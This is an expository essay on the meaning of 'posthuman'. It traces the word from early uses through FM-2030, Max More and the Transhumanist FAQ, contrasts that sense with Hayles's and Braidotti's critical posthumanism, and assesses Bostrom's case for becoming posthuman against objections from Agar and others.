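# "Posthuman": the transhumanist term for beings far beyond present human capacities

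## What do transhumanists mean by "posthuman", and where did the word come from?

In transhumanist writing, a posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. Transhumanism is the view that using technology to overcome basic human limits, such as ageing and limited intelligence, is possible and desirable. An organised movement grew up around that view from the late 1980s, much of it in California. Transhumanists use "posthuman" for what people might become if they fully overcame those limits.

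The usual reference text is the Transhumanist FAQ. Its current version makes up most of *What is Transhumanism?*, a website run by the transhumanist association Humanity+. *What is Transhumanism?* uses "posthuman" for "possible future beings whose basic capacities so radically exceed those of present humans" that they are no longer "unambiguously human". The philosopher Bostrom put the first version of the FAQ together in the late 1990s and recalls that more than fifty people commented on the drafts (Bostrom, 2005), so it is about as close to an agreed position as the movement has.

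Under this definition, posthumans could share a world with people who never changed themselves. The word "posthuman" does not imply that humans are gone, and it does not mean whatever comes after the human era.

Humanity+ reports that many transhumanists hope for intellects as far above any living genius as humans are above other primates. They also want freedom from disease and ageing, control over their own moods and desires, and states of consciousness that present brains cannot reach. The FAQ adds that an indefinitely long, healthy, active life would probably be enough by itself to make someone posthuman, provided they kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence.

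According to the FAQ, posthumans could be wholly synthetic artificial intelligences (though whether AI systems count as posthuman is disputed), enhanced uploads, or biological humans changed profoundly by many small augmentations. The biological route would probably require either redesigning the organism with advanced nanotechnology, which means building things atom by atom, or some mixture of genetic engineering, drugs, anti-ageing therapies, neural interfaces and wearable computers.

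### Uploading

Uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. In the procedure Bostrom outlines, technicians would scan a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into powerful microscopes. The scan would probably have to capture the strength and stability of each connection between neurons as well as the wiring. From the scan, technicians would reconstruct the brain's network of neurons, combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a supercomputer. If this worked, the mind would continue as software, with its memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Humanity+ also describes a more gradual method, in which artificial parts replace the neurons one at a time until the whole cortex is synthetic.

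The idea of uploading relies on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role (what causes it, and how it affects behaviour and other mental states) and that any suitable material can fill that role. Max More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that most transhumanists accept some form of functionalism. But functionalism supports at most the claim that the upload would have a mind like yours. Transhumanists disagree about whether it would *be* you, a question that is harder to answer if several copies are running.

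An upload is also not yet a posthuman, because a faithful copy running at ordinary speed would have ordinary capacities. This is presumably why the FAQ lists "enhanced" uploads. Software should be easier to enhance than tissue, though. Humanity+ reckons that an upload on a computer a thousand times as powerful as a brain would think a thousand times as fast. At that speed, it would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

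### Earlier uses of the word

Transhumanists did not coin "posthuman". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's first citation for the adjective is from a 1916 work of nonfiction, *Poverty and Social Progress*. Its author, M. Parmelee, imagined a "post-human animal" that was no longer even mammalian, and doubted that it could run an economy without some formal organisation. Twenty years later, H. P. Lovecraft wrote of a "post-human beetle race" that arises after humanity has died out. The FAQ's first warning rules out this usage, because Lovecraft's beetles are posthuman only in the sense that they come after us.

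The word may have an older use. In 2001, Steve Nichols objected on a transhumanist mailing list that the occultist Helena Blavatsky had been writing about "post-humans" since 1888. More (2001), in *The non-existence of posthumans*, did not dispute the date but answered that Blavatsky was a mystic whose idea had nothing to do with his own.

The noun was closer to the transhumanist sense from the start. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a 1954 magazine story by Daniel Galouye, in which post-humans have completed a "natural metamorphosis" and a character who has not undergone it "could still die". Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* (1985) has "borderline posthumans" and a posthuman solar system of many factions. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996), the manifesto of More's branch of transhumanism, includes the novel in the reading list at the end.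 This does not prove that More took the word from Sterling, but it does mean that the word appeared in books his circle read.

The word "transhumanism" has a separate history. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed it in 1957 for "man remaining man, but transcending himself", a definition that does not include becoming posthuman.

### FM-2030 and the transitional human

The futurist F. M. Esfandiary used "transhuman", short for "transitional human", to mean someone who forms an evolutionary link between humans and the posthumans to come. He taught courses on the future at New York's New School for Social Research in the 1960s. The Los Angeles Times' *Are You Ready?* reported in 1989 that he had later renamed himself FM-2030 to symbolise his confidence in the future.

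That year he published *Are You a Transhuman?*, a paperback of 25 self-tests. Most of them measure how up to date the reader is. The opening one concerns vocabulary, and a reader who still says "Third World" instead of "developing regions" does badly. The last, Monitor 25, is about the reader's body and circumstances. Kathryn Aegis (1998), who posted eleven of its questions to a mailing list, gives these among others:

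- Do you have a high-tech body, with implants, transplants or smart limbs?
- Does your brain contain a pacemaker or electrodes?
- Are you androgynous?
- Do you carry portable telecommunications on your body?
- Are you free of ties of kinship, ethnicity and nationality?
- Have you ever left the planet on a space mission?
- Have you ever died and come back?

FM-2030 called anyone who scores above 7 "a rare being", a forerunner of the posthumans he was sure would evolve later in the 21st century. He did not think such people had to hold advanced opinions or want to speed up evolution. He wrote that many of them were unaware of their bridging role.

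The FAQ's authors were unimpressed. It is unclear, they object, why anybody with enhanced body parts or a nomadic life is any closer to being posthuman than the rest of us. Bostrom makes the same complaint in his history of the movement, with a nose job and a lot of time on jet planes as his examples. (He drafted the FAQ, so this is one objection and not two.)

The FAQ's criticism seems plainly right about the questions on travel and family ties. It is less secure about implants, because the FAQ's own biological route to posthumanity consists of many small augmentations that accumulate. If that route is open, someone who already has a few of them has surely made a start. The FAQ's best defense is that closeness to posthumanity depends on capacity. A brain pacemaker usually restores something that most people already have, so it brings its owner no nearer to a capacity that no human has. The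 checklist is also dated, since carrying a telephone, which counted as a sign of the coming species in 1989, now indicates very little.

Later transhumanists kept FM-2030's word for the intermediate stage but never settled who counts as transhuman. In the 1996 manifesto, More held that we become transhuman only once we have fully absorbed Extropian values and consciously transformed ourselves. Five years later, in the exchange with Nichols, he described the transhuman stage as one of peripheral alterations to the body, which began centuries ago with ear trumpets and eyeglasses. This definition would include most people over fifty, whereas the earlier one would include only a few committed Extropians. Humanity+ concedes that the concept is too vague to settle whether we are already transhuman. It does insist that a *transhumanist* is only someone who advocates transhumanism and need not be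 a transhuman or claim to be one, a distinction journalists tend to miss.

### Max More's two tests

The philosopher Max More, who had moved from Britain to California, did the most to make the posthuman the declared goal of a movement. He and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. More's branch of transhumanism, Extropianism, takes its name from "extropy", a term Morrow coined and More used for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement.

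More's definition of transhumanism dates from 1990 and survives in two wordings. The one he quotes in his later essay refers to philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limitations, by means of science and technology and guided by "life-promoting principles and values". The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, a separate document from the one on Humanity+'s website, includes both that wording and a blunter one from the sixth issue of *Extropy*. The blunter version covers any philosophy that tries to "guide us towards a posthuman condition", which makes the posthuman the goal of transhumanism rather than a by-product of enhancement.

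The manifesto *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) describes humans as "a transitional stage standing between our animal heritage and our posthuman future". More thus applied to the whole species an adjective that FM-2030 had used for a few unusual individuals.

For a criterion one has to go to a shorter essay. More, in *From Human to Posthuman*, distinguishes two ways of defining the transition. (The essay bears no date, but it lists five Extropian principles that More replaced with a set of seven in 1998, so he probably wrote it before then.)

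The physical test is that we have modified our inherited genetics, physiology and brain chemistry so deeply that "we can no longer be usefully classified with Homo Sapiens". The psychological test is that we have a different motivational structure from humans, or can at least change our own. More's examples are control over the direction, strength and timing of sexual desire, and complete control over mood through neurochemistry.

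More's *Beyond the Machine* gives some of the reasoning behind the psychological test. He points out that many brain pathways run from the amygdala, a centre of emotion, to the cortex, but few run the other way, so people find it hard to shut off an emotion once it has started. He suggests that new pathways between the two could let us notice our emotions more clearly and alter them. He regards that as a gain in freedom, and considers a compulsive eater who cannot stop to be still partly a mechanism.

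More's physical test concerns species membership, whereas the definition in Humanity+'s FAQ concerns capacities, so a being can meet one without meeting the other. A family whose doctors had rewritten its genome so thoroughly that its members could not have children with anyone else could fairly be said to have left *Homo sapiens*. But if they were no cleverer, healthier or longer-lived than their neighbours, they would not be posthuman in the FAQ's sense. The eight-hundred-year-old woman is the reverse case. If her doctors kept her alive by steady repair and left her genome alone, she would probably be posthuman by the FAQ's definition but might well still be human by More's test. An artificial intelligence built from scratch fits that test even less well, since it never had any inherited genetics to modify.

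More himself did not keep the two ideas separate. The 1996 manifesto describes posthumans as persons of "unprecedented" physical, intellectual and psychological capacity, which is the FAQ's idea in other words. When Nichols spoke of being posthuman already, More combined them in his reply. He said that being posthuman means having made the control functions of one's genes irrelevant, massively upgraded one's cognitive architecture and transformed one's psychology. He argued that people who take smart drugs or undergo gene therapy have done none of this and belong to the same gene pool as everyone else. He worried that claims like Nichols's would get transhumanists dismissed as "another wacko bunch". The FAQ states just as firmly that no change of self-conception can make anyone posthuman.

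Neither More nor the FAQ gives a threshold for how far a capacity must exceed ours. Bostrom's 2008 definition at least names the capacities that count, but the FAQ has only "so radically". More's "usefully" depends on who is classifying, and a geneticist and a court might stop using the label *Homo sapiens* at very different points. The psychological test is also a matter of degree, since More lists Prozac among the first steps toward becoming posthuman. The definitions also differ slightly on doubtful cases. A being that is only *ambiguously* human could qualify under the FAQ's wording, while More's later formula, "no longer accurately described as human", seems to require more than doubt.

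This matters mainly for people with moderate enhancements, who would come first on the biological route. A former human who now thinks a thousand times faster than we do, never ages and edits its own desires is posthuman by anyone's definition.

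## How does it differ from the posthuman of Hayles and Braidotti?

Outside transhumanism, many scholars in literature, philosophy and cultural studies use "posthuman" for a changed understanding of what human beings are. In this sense, a person can be posthuman today without any enhancement. Their work is called critical posthumanism. Two of its most prominent figures are N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar, and Rosi Braidotti, a philosopher in the tradition of French anti-humanist thought. Both think we should give up a certain picture of the human being.

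### The humanist picture

Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, calls this picture the liberal humanist subject ("subject" here means a self that thinks and acts). She takes this account from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, who traced it to Hobbes and Locke. In this account, the individual owns himself and his capacities, owes society nothing for them, and is free to the extent that he does not depend on the wills of others. He supposedly owned himself before any market existed, so he can sell his labour on one. Macpherson objected that such people were a product of market society and were only later imagined in a state of nature.

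Braidotti's complaint is more about who fits this idea of the human. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she takes Leonardo's Vitruvian Man as its emblem and argues that the supposedly universal "Man" is implicitly male, white, urban and heterosexual, speaks a standard language and holds full citizenship. Everyone else ranks below him. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, critics hold that this universal figure helped Europeans justify slavery and colonialism.

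A defender of humanism can reply that slavers and colonisers betrayed the ideal, and that the remedy is to apply it properly. Wolfe (2010) offers an answer in *What Is Posthumanism?*. He shares many humanist aims, including respect for disabled people and protection of animals from cruelty. But he argues that some advocates of these causes end up valuing disabled people or animals for how closely they match a standard picture of "us", and that this standard was the original problem. His criticism seems right about some arguments for animal rights, though it probably doesn't apply to those that rest only on an animal's capacity to suffer.

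### Hayles on information and the body

Hayles describes the posthuman as a point of view, which she characterises by four assumptions:

- Informational pattern matters more than the material that carries it, so having a biological body is an accident of history.
- Consciousness, which Western thinkers long took for the seat of identity, is a late product of evolution and a minor part of the mind.
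- The body is the first prosthesis we learn to use, and adding or substituting others continues a process that began before birth.
- Human beings can join seamlessly with intelligent machines, because there is no essential difference between bodily existence and computer simulation.

Hayles is describing a view she found in several places, and she accepts only some of it. She readily accepts the demotion of consciousness, and writes in her conclusion that conscious agency was never "in control". She objects most to the first assumption. She also resists treating the body as mere equipment, and she accepts the fourth assumption only within limits. People can work closely with machines, she argues, but evolution has shaped human bodies, and through them human thought, in ways that no machine shares.

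Hayles's book began with her horror at a passage in *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In Moravec's version of uploading, a robot surgeon purees a patient's brain layer by layer and transfers the information in each layer to a computer. The patient wakes in a metal body with the same consciousness as before. She chose this scenario partly because it is such a pure case of treating information as more important than the body.

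She also thinks Moravec keeps the old humanist subject. In his story "you" choose the operation, and your mastery of technology makes you immortal, so the autonomous individual survives with greater powers than ever. Weiss summarises the charge in *Posthuman Pleasures* by saying that this dominant image of the posthuman brings back the worst of the liberal humanist self.

This is weak as an argument that uploading would fail. In a later essay, *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles restates her case that Claude Shannon defined information as a probability function for specific purposes, and that others wrongly stretched the idea to cover consciousness. Russell Blackford replied on the website of the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, that she "never did make out her case", although he largely shares her doubts about uploading.

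I think Blackford is right, though this is a blunt judgment of a book that is mostly history. Showing that people overextended a concept does not show that only brain tissue can do what a brain does. Hayles's point about evolved bodies is stronger, but an advocate of uploading could answer it by simulating the body too. Her point still gives us good reason to doubt that a brain copied without its body would carry on unchanged.

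In the other half of the book, Hayles explains how we could be posthuman already. She says that "even a biologically unaltered Homo sapiens counts as posthuman", because being posthuman depends on how we conceive of the self. For example, she has started saying that her sleep agent wants to rest while her food agent wants to go to the store. She suggests that anyone who thinks this way begins to see the single "I" as a collection of agents working together.

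Hayles's more substantial example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships. When a system failed on one navy vessel, the crew had to calculate their position with charts and pocket calculators. Hutchins found that the team had settled into a solution before any member understood what it was. Hayles concludes that thinking is spread across people and their equipment, and has been for thousands of years.

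On the last page of *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles goes further and proposes that we have always been posthuman. This seems to conflict with the word "became" in her title, though she warns that the title is partly ironic. The two claims are consistent if human thinking always depended on bodies, tools and surroundings, and only our recognition of this is new.

### Braidotti's two strands

Braidotti combines a critique of humanism's ideal of "Man" as the standard for all people with a critique of human-centredness, the ranking of our species above all others. In a later essay, Braidotti (2019) defines the "posthuman predicament" as the convergence of the two critiques.

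Someone can accept either critique without the other. A campaigner who wants human rights for apes has given up some human-centredness but kept the humanist idea of rights. Braidotti's own example is biotechnology companies, which she argues already disregard the boundary between species because they can profit from seeds, animal cells and human genetic data alike. She calls this an opportunistic form of post-anthropocentrism, so she clearly does not think that giving up human-centredness is good in itself.

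In her account of the posthuman, Braidotti draws on Spinoza, who held that mind and matter belong to a single substance. She adds that living matter organises itself, and uses the Greek word *zoe* for the life that humans share with everything else alive. She sees a person as made up of relations with other people, animals, machines and the planet. She insists that this self is still "embodied and embedded", meaning that it has a particular body in a particular place and must answer for what it does from there. She wants an ethics based on these connections rather than on individual self-interest or a shared fear of catastrophe.

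It is unclear how much this ethics would rule out. A malaria parasite is as self-organising as its host, and knowing that both are alive and connected does not help a doctor decide which to save. Her account is more persuasive as a description of how much a person depends on other things than as a way to settle conflicts between them.

Braidotti calls herself "rather technophilic" and welcomes new combinations of people and machines, but she rejects the "trans-humanist fantasy" of escaping the finite, bodily self. She divides posthuman thought into three strands, none of which is transhumanism.

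### The two senses compared

Transhumanists use "posthuman" for beings who can do far more than present humans, while Hayles and Braidotti use it mainly for a changed understanding of human beings. Braidotti thinks biotechnology and digital networks have altered how we live, but her version does not require anyone to be cleverer or longer-lived than people are now.

| | Transhumanist sense | Critical sense |
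|---|---|---|
| What the word names | A possible being with capacities far beyond any present human's | A new understanding of the human, or the historical condition that calls for one |
| Does it apply now? | No | Yes |
| How one becomes posthuman | Radical technological change to brain and body | For Hayles, by coming to think of the self differently; for Braidotti, through the decline of humanism and human-centredness |
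| Attitude to humanism | Extends it | Criticises it, while often keeping some of its values |
| Attitude to the body | Something to improve, replace or perhaps leave behind | Essential to thought and selfhood |

### Who had the word first?

Humanity+ objects to the second usage in its FAQ. It says some authors write as though we could become posthuman by changing our self-conception, which it calls "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning". It does not name them, but Hayles did write that people become posthuman because they think they are.

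A 1977 essay by the literary critic Ihab Hassan, "Prometheus as Performer: Towards a Posthumanist Culture?", weakens the transhumanist claim to the original meaning. Hassan suggested that five hundred years of humanism might be ending, as humanism turned into something "we must helplessly call post-humanism". He was writing about a change in culture and ideas, eleven years before the first issue of *Extropy*.

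Hassan only partly supports the critics, though. In the same passage he said that the human *form* might be changing radically, which is closer to what transhumanists have in mind. Hayles distinguishes his "posthumanism" from the more radical idea of the posthuman, which she says appeared later. The critical movement also took shape rather late. Herbrechter (2024), in *Un Learning to Be Human*, credits Donna Haraway's 1985 "Cyborg Manifesto" with preparing the ground, but calls a reader published in 2000 arguably the first book to treat posthumanism explicitly as a continuing critique of humanism from within.

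The FAQ's case is reasonable for the noun "posthuman". Science-fiction writers were using it for transformed beings decades before Hayles, and transhumanists adopted that sense before her book appeared. The case is poor for the wider family of words, where Hassan came first. "Corruption" is also the wrong description of a usage that has its own history in cultural criticism. The adjective's earliest recorded uses come from neither transhumanism nor cultural criticism.

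### Is transhumanism just more humanism?

Wolfe finds transhumanist ideals "quite identifiably humanist" because transhumanists prize rationality, autonomy and human perfectibility and dream of rising above our animal origins. Hayles adds that transhumanists focus on the individual's escape from limits and neglect society.

This criticism does not show that transhumanists are inconsistent. They hope to surpass human limits, and most never promised to surpass humanism. Humanity+ says that transhumanism "can be viewed as an extension of humanism", and Wolfe acknowledges that many proponents agree. The remaining question is whether the humanist ideal of the autonomous individual is a mistake, and pointing out that transhumanists hold this ideal does not answer it.

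CASTAC's *Transhumanism, Tragic Humanism, and The View From Nowhere* (2017), a post on an anthropology blog, disputes Hayles and Wolfe's view that transhumanism is still a form of humanism. It argues that transhumanists are anxious about extinction and enthusiastic enough about non-human flourishing to have left humanism behind. This argument fits transhumanists who would welcome wholly synthetic posthumans better than those who mainly want to avoid dying.

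Hayles complains more specifically that Bostrom writes about making anti-ageing technology widely available without considering population growth, scarce resources or the cost to the young of supporting the old. She illustrates what is missing with Nancy Kress's story "Beggars in Spain", in which a rich man pays for a daughter who never needs to sleep. His wife unexpectedly has twins, and the other girl is ordinary. Children who don't need sleep, called the Sleepless, outdo their contemporaries, turn out to resist ageing, and meet growing hostility. Some of them start to wonder what they owe to people who have little to offer in return.

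That is a good question for anyone who thinks of enhancement as a private purchase. But Hayles overstates the silence, since the FAQ has entries on whether new technologies will benefit only the rich and whether longer lives will worsen overpopulation. She is also less hostile to transhumanism than her earlier book suggests. She finds it almost undeniable that humans and their technology evolve together, and she credits transhumanists with trying to work out where this is heading.

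### Crossed labels and attempts to join the traditions

The shared vocabulary causes confusion. Bendle (2002), in *Teleportation, Cyborgs and the Posthuman Ideology*, calls the movement led by Max More "posthumanism" and treats transhumanism as its "more moderate version". He then quotes Hassan's forecast as though the Extropians had fulfilled it, and draws on Hayles to criticise them. This makes Hayles a critic of posthumanism in Bendle's sense, although her field now usually uses the word for a school of thought she helped found.

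Bendle lists the philosopher Keith Ansell Pearson among the movement's representatives, but Braidotti cites his warning against fantasies of technologically driven evolution.

Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, proposes a tidier division. He would use "transhumanism" for writing about humans becoming technology, especially AI, or being replaced by it, and keep "critical posthumanism" for the continuing critique of humanism. This would help readers of critical theory, but Humanity+ could fairly object to the inclusion of replacement. It defines transhumanism as a movement to improve the human condition, which is hard to reconcile with machines replacing us.

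Others have tried to encourage discussion between the two traditions. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando wrote about the body for *Post- and Transhumanism* (2014), an introduction to both. In 2017 the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner and James Hughes, who had worked on the Transhumanist FAQ, helped establish the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, which is open to every sense of "posthuman".

A transhumanist can accept that thinking depends on bodies, tools and other people and still want to live for eight hundred years. Hayles's account of the mind is also compatible with neural implants. The deeper disagreement is about death. More calls it "the greatest evil" and wants to abolish it, whereas Hayles hopes for a posthuman that "recognizes and celebrates finitude as a condition of human being". They disagree about what makes a life good, so better definitions would not settle the matter.

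## Would it be good to become posthuman?

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, gives the best-known philosophical argument that outgrowing human limits could make a life better. He begins by saying that the word "posthuman" often causes more confusion than clarity, and that we might do better with another term. He keeps it because readers would look for the subject under that name, then defines it precisely.

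For Bostrom, a posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who has no new technology to help. He lists three general central capacities:

- **Healthspan:** the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
- **Cognition:** memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as appreciating music, humour or mathematics.
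- **Emotion:** the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

Bostrom requires only one posthuman capacity, so he would count a man in full health at 170 with an ordinary mind as posthuman. Like the eight-hundred-year-old woman, this man might not qualify under definitions that require ceasing to be human, such as More's physical test. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, draws the same contrast between Bostrom, whose posthumans may still belong to the human species, and FM-2030, whose posthumans no longer do. Bostrom accepts that a posthuman could also be human, depending on how broadly we use the word "human".

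Someone who has such a capacity is posthuman whether or not they use it. A woman of thirty whose doctors had permanently stopped her ageing would already count as posthuman, though for some years she would seem no different from friends her age.

### Two claims and five levels of objection

Bostrom argues that some possible posthuman modes of being (sets of capacities and other general parameters of a life) would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. These claims are separate because a life can be better than yours without it being good for you to become the person living it. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, but if Bloggs's whole personality were replaced by Haydn's, Bloggs might no longer exist.

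Both claims are modest, since Bostrom grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched and that some people would have good reason not to become posthuman. He defines a good life as one that is good for the person living it. A good mode of being is one that normally adds to such a life, as health and money do, even though people are occasionally murdered for their money.

He sorts the objections into five levels:

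- **Level 0:** it can't be done.
- **Level 1:** it would be too difficult, risky or expensive.
- **Level 2:** it would be too bad for society, for example through inequality or conflict.
- **Level 3:** posthuman lives would be worse than human lives.
- **Level 4:** posthuman lives might be as good or better, but we couldn't benefit from becoming posthuman.

Bostrom addresses only levels 3 and 4. Even if he succeeds completely, it doesn't follow that anyone should try to become posthuman. His claims could all be true even if the treatment killed half its patients and gave the rest wonderful lives.

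### Do people already want this?

Bostrom presents his view as a conservative extension of ordinary values. He argues that people already seek more of each capacity. They install airbags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work, and they spend heavily on education and drink coffee to stay alert. He also argues that, for healthspan and cognition, the people best placed to judge a further gain seem especially likely to want it.

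Old people are the best judges of how much a longer healthspan is worth. Bostrom cites a study that asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up for excellent health. It found that 40.8% would give up none, and another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve. The patients' surrogates expected them to give up considerably more. Bostrom compares this with paraplegia, which many able-bodied people think would make life not worth living, though most paraplegics find their lives worth living.

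This is good evidence that outsiders underrate life in frail old age. It is much weaker evidence about living for centuries, because a woman of ninety can strongly want another year without having any view about living to three hundred. Bostrom also notes that people close to death may be worse judges if their fear of it is irrational.

Bostrom also cites a 2005 poll for ABC News and USA Today, in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Yet 64% said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people gave culturally approved answers about accepting death when the question was idle, and came closer to saying what they want when it was practical.

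The answers may differ because the questions brought different kinds of old age to mind. The pollsters told people to answer the first question from their own expectations of old age, which are often grim. The other question described a regimen that would lead most of us to imagine reaching 100 in decent shape. This explanation still suits Bostrom's argument fairly well, since he is offering healthy years. But 100 is within the present human range (Jeanne Calment reached 122), so neither answer is much evidence about whether people want a posthuman lifespan.

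Bostrom makes a better argument for healthspan, one that doesn't rely on a poll, in *Human vs. Posthuman* (2007), an exchange of letters in a bioethics journal. He says that avoiding cancer does not stop being desirable seventy years after birth. He estimates that life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years if medicine eliminated lethal diseases and other causes of death stayed constant. Anyone who rejects this argument has to say at what age a fatal disease becomes acceptable, or identify a drawback that builds up over the years, perhaps boredom. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom allows that Beethoven, if he were still alive, might have become rigid and grumpy and talked only about his youth, though he might also have kept growing as an artist.

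### Are the gifted better judges?

For cognition, Bostrom relies on anecdote and personal observation. He says musically gifted people tend to work harder at improving than people with no ear for music. To rule out money and fame as motives, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most able would still work at least as hard as the others to develop their talents. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but he sees no similar decline in the value of extra ability as people become more able.

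He raises the obvious difficulty in a footnote. If people became able only by working at it, the most able would be those who were keenest from the start, and their desire for more ability would reflect their temperament rather than a better understanding of what ability is worth. He calls this a "complication" but doesn't pursue it. A fairer test would look at people who became good at something without choosing to, such as children whose parents made them practise the violin. Some of them stop playing as soon as they leave home.

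Bostrom thinks it implausible that gains in capacity would be rewarding up to the present human maximum and worthless beyond it. That seems right, because nothing makes the current maximum a natural stopping point. But this argument supports only a small increase beyond the maximum, while Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" requires a very large one. For example, a basketball player who is two metres tall might well be glad to be taller, but at four metres he would have difficulty using ordinary doors and chairs, and would probably have heart problems.

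This is close to the position of the philosopher Nicholas Agar, Bostrom's most persistent critic and his opponent in the 2007 letters. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post on Agar's later work, notes that an earlier book of his defended a liberal form of positive eugenics. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, quotes Agar's view that enhancement is generally good but that "it's possible to have too much of" it. Agar accepts improvements to levels within or close to what humans can now achieve but rejects those that "greatly exceed" it, which is almost exactly where Bostrom's definition begins.

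The case is weakest for emotion. Bostrom finds it hard to say what a posthuman emotional capacity would be, and does not insist that one is possible. He suggests that we may be unable to appreciate posthuman feelings, just as a child cannot understand why adults care so much about romantic love.

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) objects that capacities do not reliably produce good lives. He borrows the example of Cynthia, whose great empathy and emotional intelligence could have made her a kind social worker. She instead uses them to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees.

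Cynthia is a poor counterexample to Bostrom because the victims are other people, and he is asking how well a life goes for the person living it. Vaccari's unhappy mathematical genius is a better one. Bostrom can answer that high intelligence *normally* helps, but Vaccari replies that normality is hard to determine. Bostrom stipulates a society adapted to posthumans roughly as ours is adapted to us. This is legitimate for a claim about what *could* be good, though it doesn't show how likely such a society is.

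### The larger space of lives

Bostrom has another argument, which does not depend on anyone's preferences. The range of possible modes of being is enormously larger for someone with posthuman capacities than for someone with present human capacities, since it includes longer lives, more thoughts and more kinds of feeling. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that the smaller range already contains all the best lives. He compares us to a tribe in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and reasonably supposes that such a large area must hold great riches.

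The larger space of posthuman lives, S<sub>P</sub>, presumably also contains worse lives than the space of human lives, S<sub>H</sub>, including longer and more intense forms of misery than any human can undergo. This is compatible with the claim that *some* posthuman lives would be very good, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to become posthuman. If S<sub>P</sub> includes everything in S<sub>H</sub>, the best life in it must be at least as good as the best human life, but the typical life could still be worse. Even if the best lives are probably posthuman, it follows that we should become posthuman only if we also have some ability to reach the good lives and avoid the bad ones.

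Hauskeller (2012), in *Reinventing Cockaigne*, doubts that we know enough about being posthuman to steer towards it. He criticises a passage in Bostrom's essay in which you have just turned 170, feel stronger than ever and listen to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Hauskeller calls such visions wish-fulfilment, compares them to Cockaigne, the mythical medieval land with walls made of sausages, and argues that their rhetoric obscures how little we know.

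The idea's roots in myth prove little by themselves, since people dreamed of flying for centuries before they built aeroplanes. But Hauskeller is right that Bostrom's birthday scene is not evidence, because Bostrom only says that the new music is better and the new games are more fun, and a sceptic would want him to show it.

Vaccari draws a stronger conclusion from this ignorance, that an unknown cannot be a reason for anything. He applies this equally to reasons *against* enhancement, such as the prospect of a posthuman nightmare. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since people explore for the sake of what they might find. It also has little force against a longer healthspan, because we know quite well what we would be getting.

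### Buying a house sight unseen

Agar's deeper objection is that S<sub>P</sub> may not include everything valuable in S<sub>H</sub>, since some wonderful experiences might be available only to humans. In the 2007 exchange he compares Bostrom to a home buyer who gives up a house he loves for one he is prepared to "purchase sight unseen".

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory of value to suggest that some posthuman goods may already be values for us, even though our brains cannot yet appreciate them. Under Lewis's theory, roughly, something is a value for you if you would desire to desire it, were you fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.

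Bostrom repeats the point in his 2007 letter. He argues that if we look carefully at our own values, we find some that we could realise fully only with posthuman capacities, and his main example is staying healthy. He adds that he is not asking us to defer to posthuman tastes.

Agar answers that Bostrom misreads Lewis, who wanted to explain the values we have, not those we might acquire after a lobotomy, decades of heroin addiction or radical enhancement. His example is a drunk who wants to drive home. Full acquaintance with drunk driving would change her mind, but only if she pictures it with human reflexes. How well a perfect being would handle the car is irrelevant, and he argues that what posthumans enjoy is likewise irrelevant to human musical values.

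Bostrom seems clearly right about health, and Agar later partly conceded the point. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, says that his argument about identity and radical enhancement "offers no grounds for rejecting radical life extension". Agar has the stronger argument about music that no human can hear properly. We can be curious about such music, but it is a stretch to say that we value it now. The case for living to 170 with an ordinary mind is therefore much stronger than the case for becoming a 170-year-old who can appreciate a new art form.

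### Would it still be you?

Even if posthuman lives are good, becoming posthuman might destroy the person it was supposed to benefit. Bostrom sees little problem with healthspan, since nobody going to bed before an anti-ageing treatment would fear failing to wake up *because it worked*. For radical changes to cognition or emotion, he thinks the case for survival is strongest under seven conditions:

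1. The change adds or strengthens capacities without sacrificing old ones.
2. It happens gradually, over a long period.
3. The person freely and competently chooses each step.
4. The new capacities do not stop her from exercising the old ones now and then.
5. She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions.
6. She keeps many of her relationships and social connections.
7. The change fits her life story and her conception of herself.

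He does not require all seven. We should not, he says, hold technological change to a stricter standard than migration or religious conversion.

Bostrom's own story fits the sixth condition poorly. While your abilities are still within the human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football with your old friends, and you find new friends to discuss things that now seem more significant. Bostrom counts this as an improvement, but Agar could use the same story as an example of what he fears.

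The main reply to worries about losing one's identity compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult differs enormously from the infant she was, yet on a generous view of identity she is the same person, so someone who became posthuman could be the same person too. On a strict view she is not, but nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up, so losing identity in that sense is no misfortune. Bostrom uses the comparison against Walter Glannon, who argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because memories and plans could not connect its earlier and later parts.

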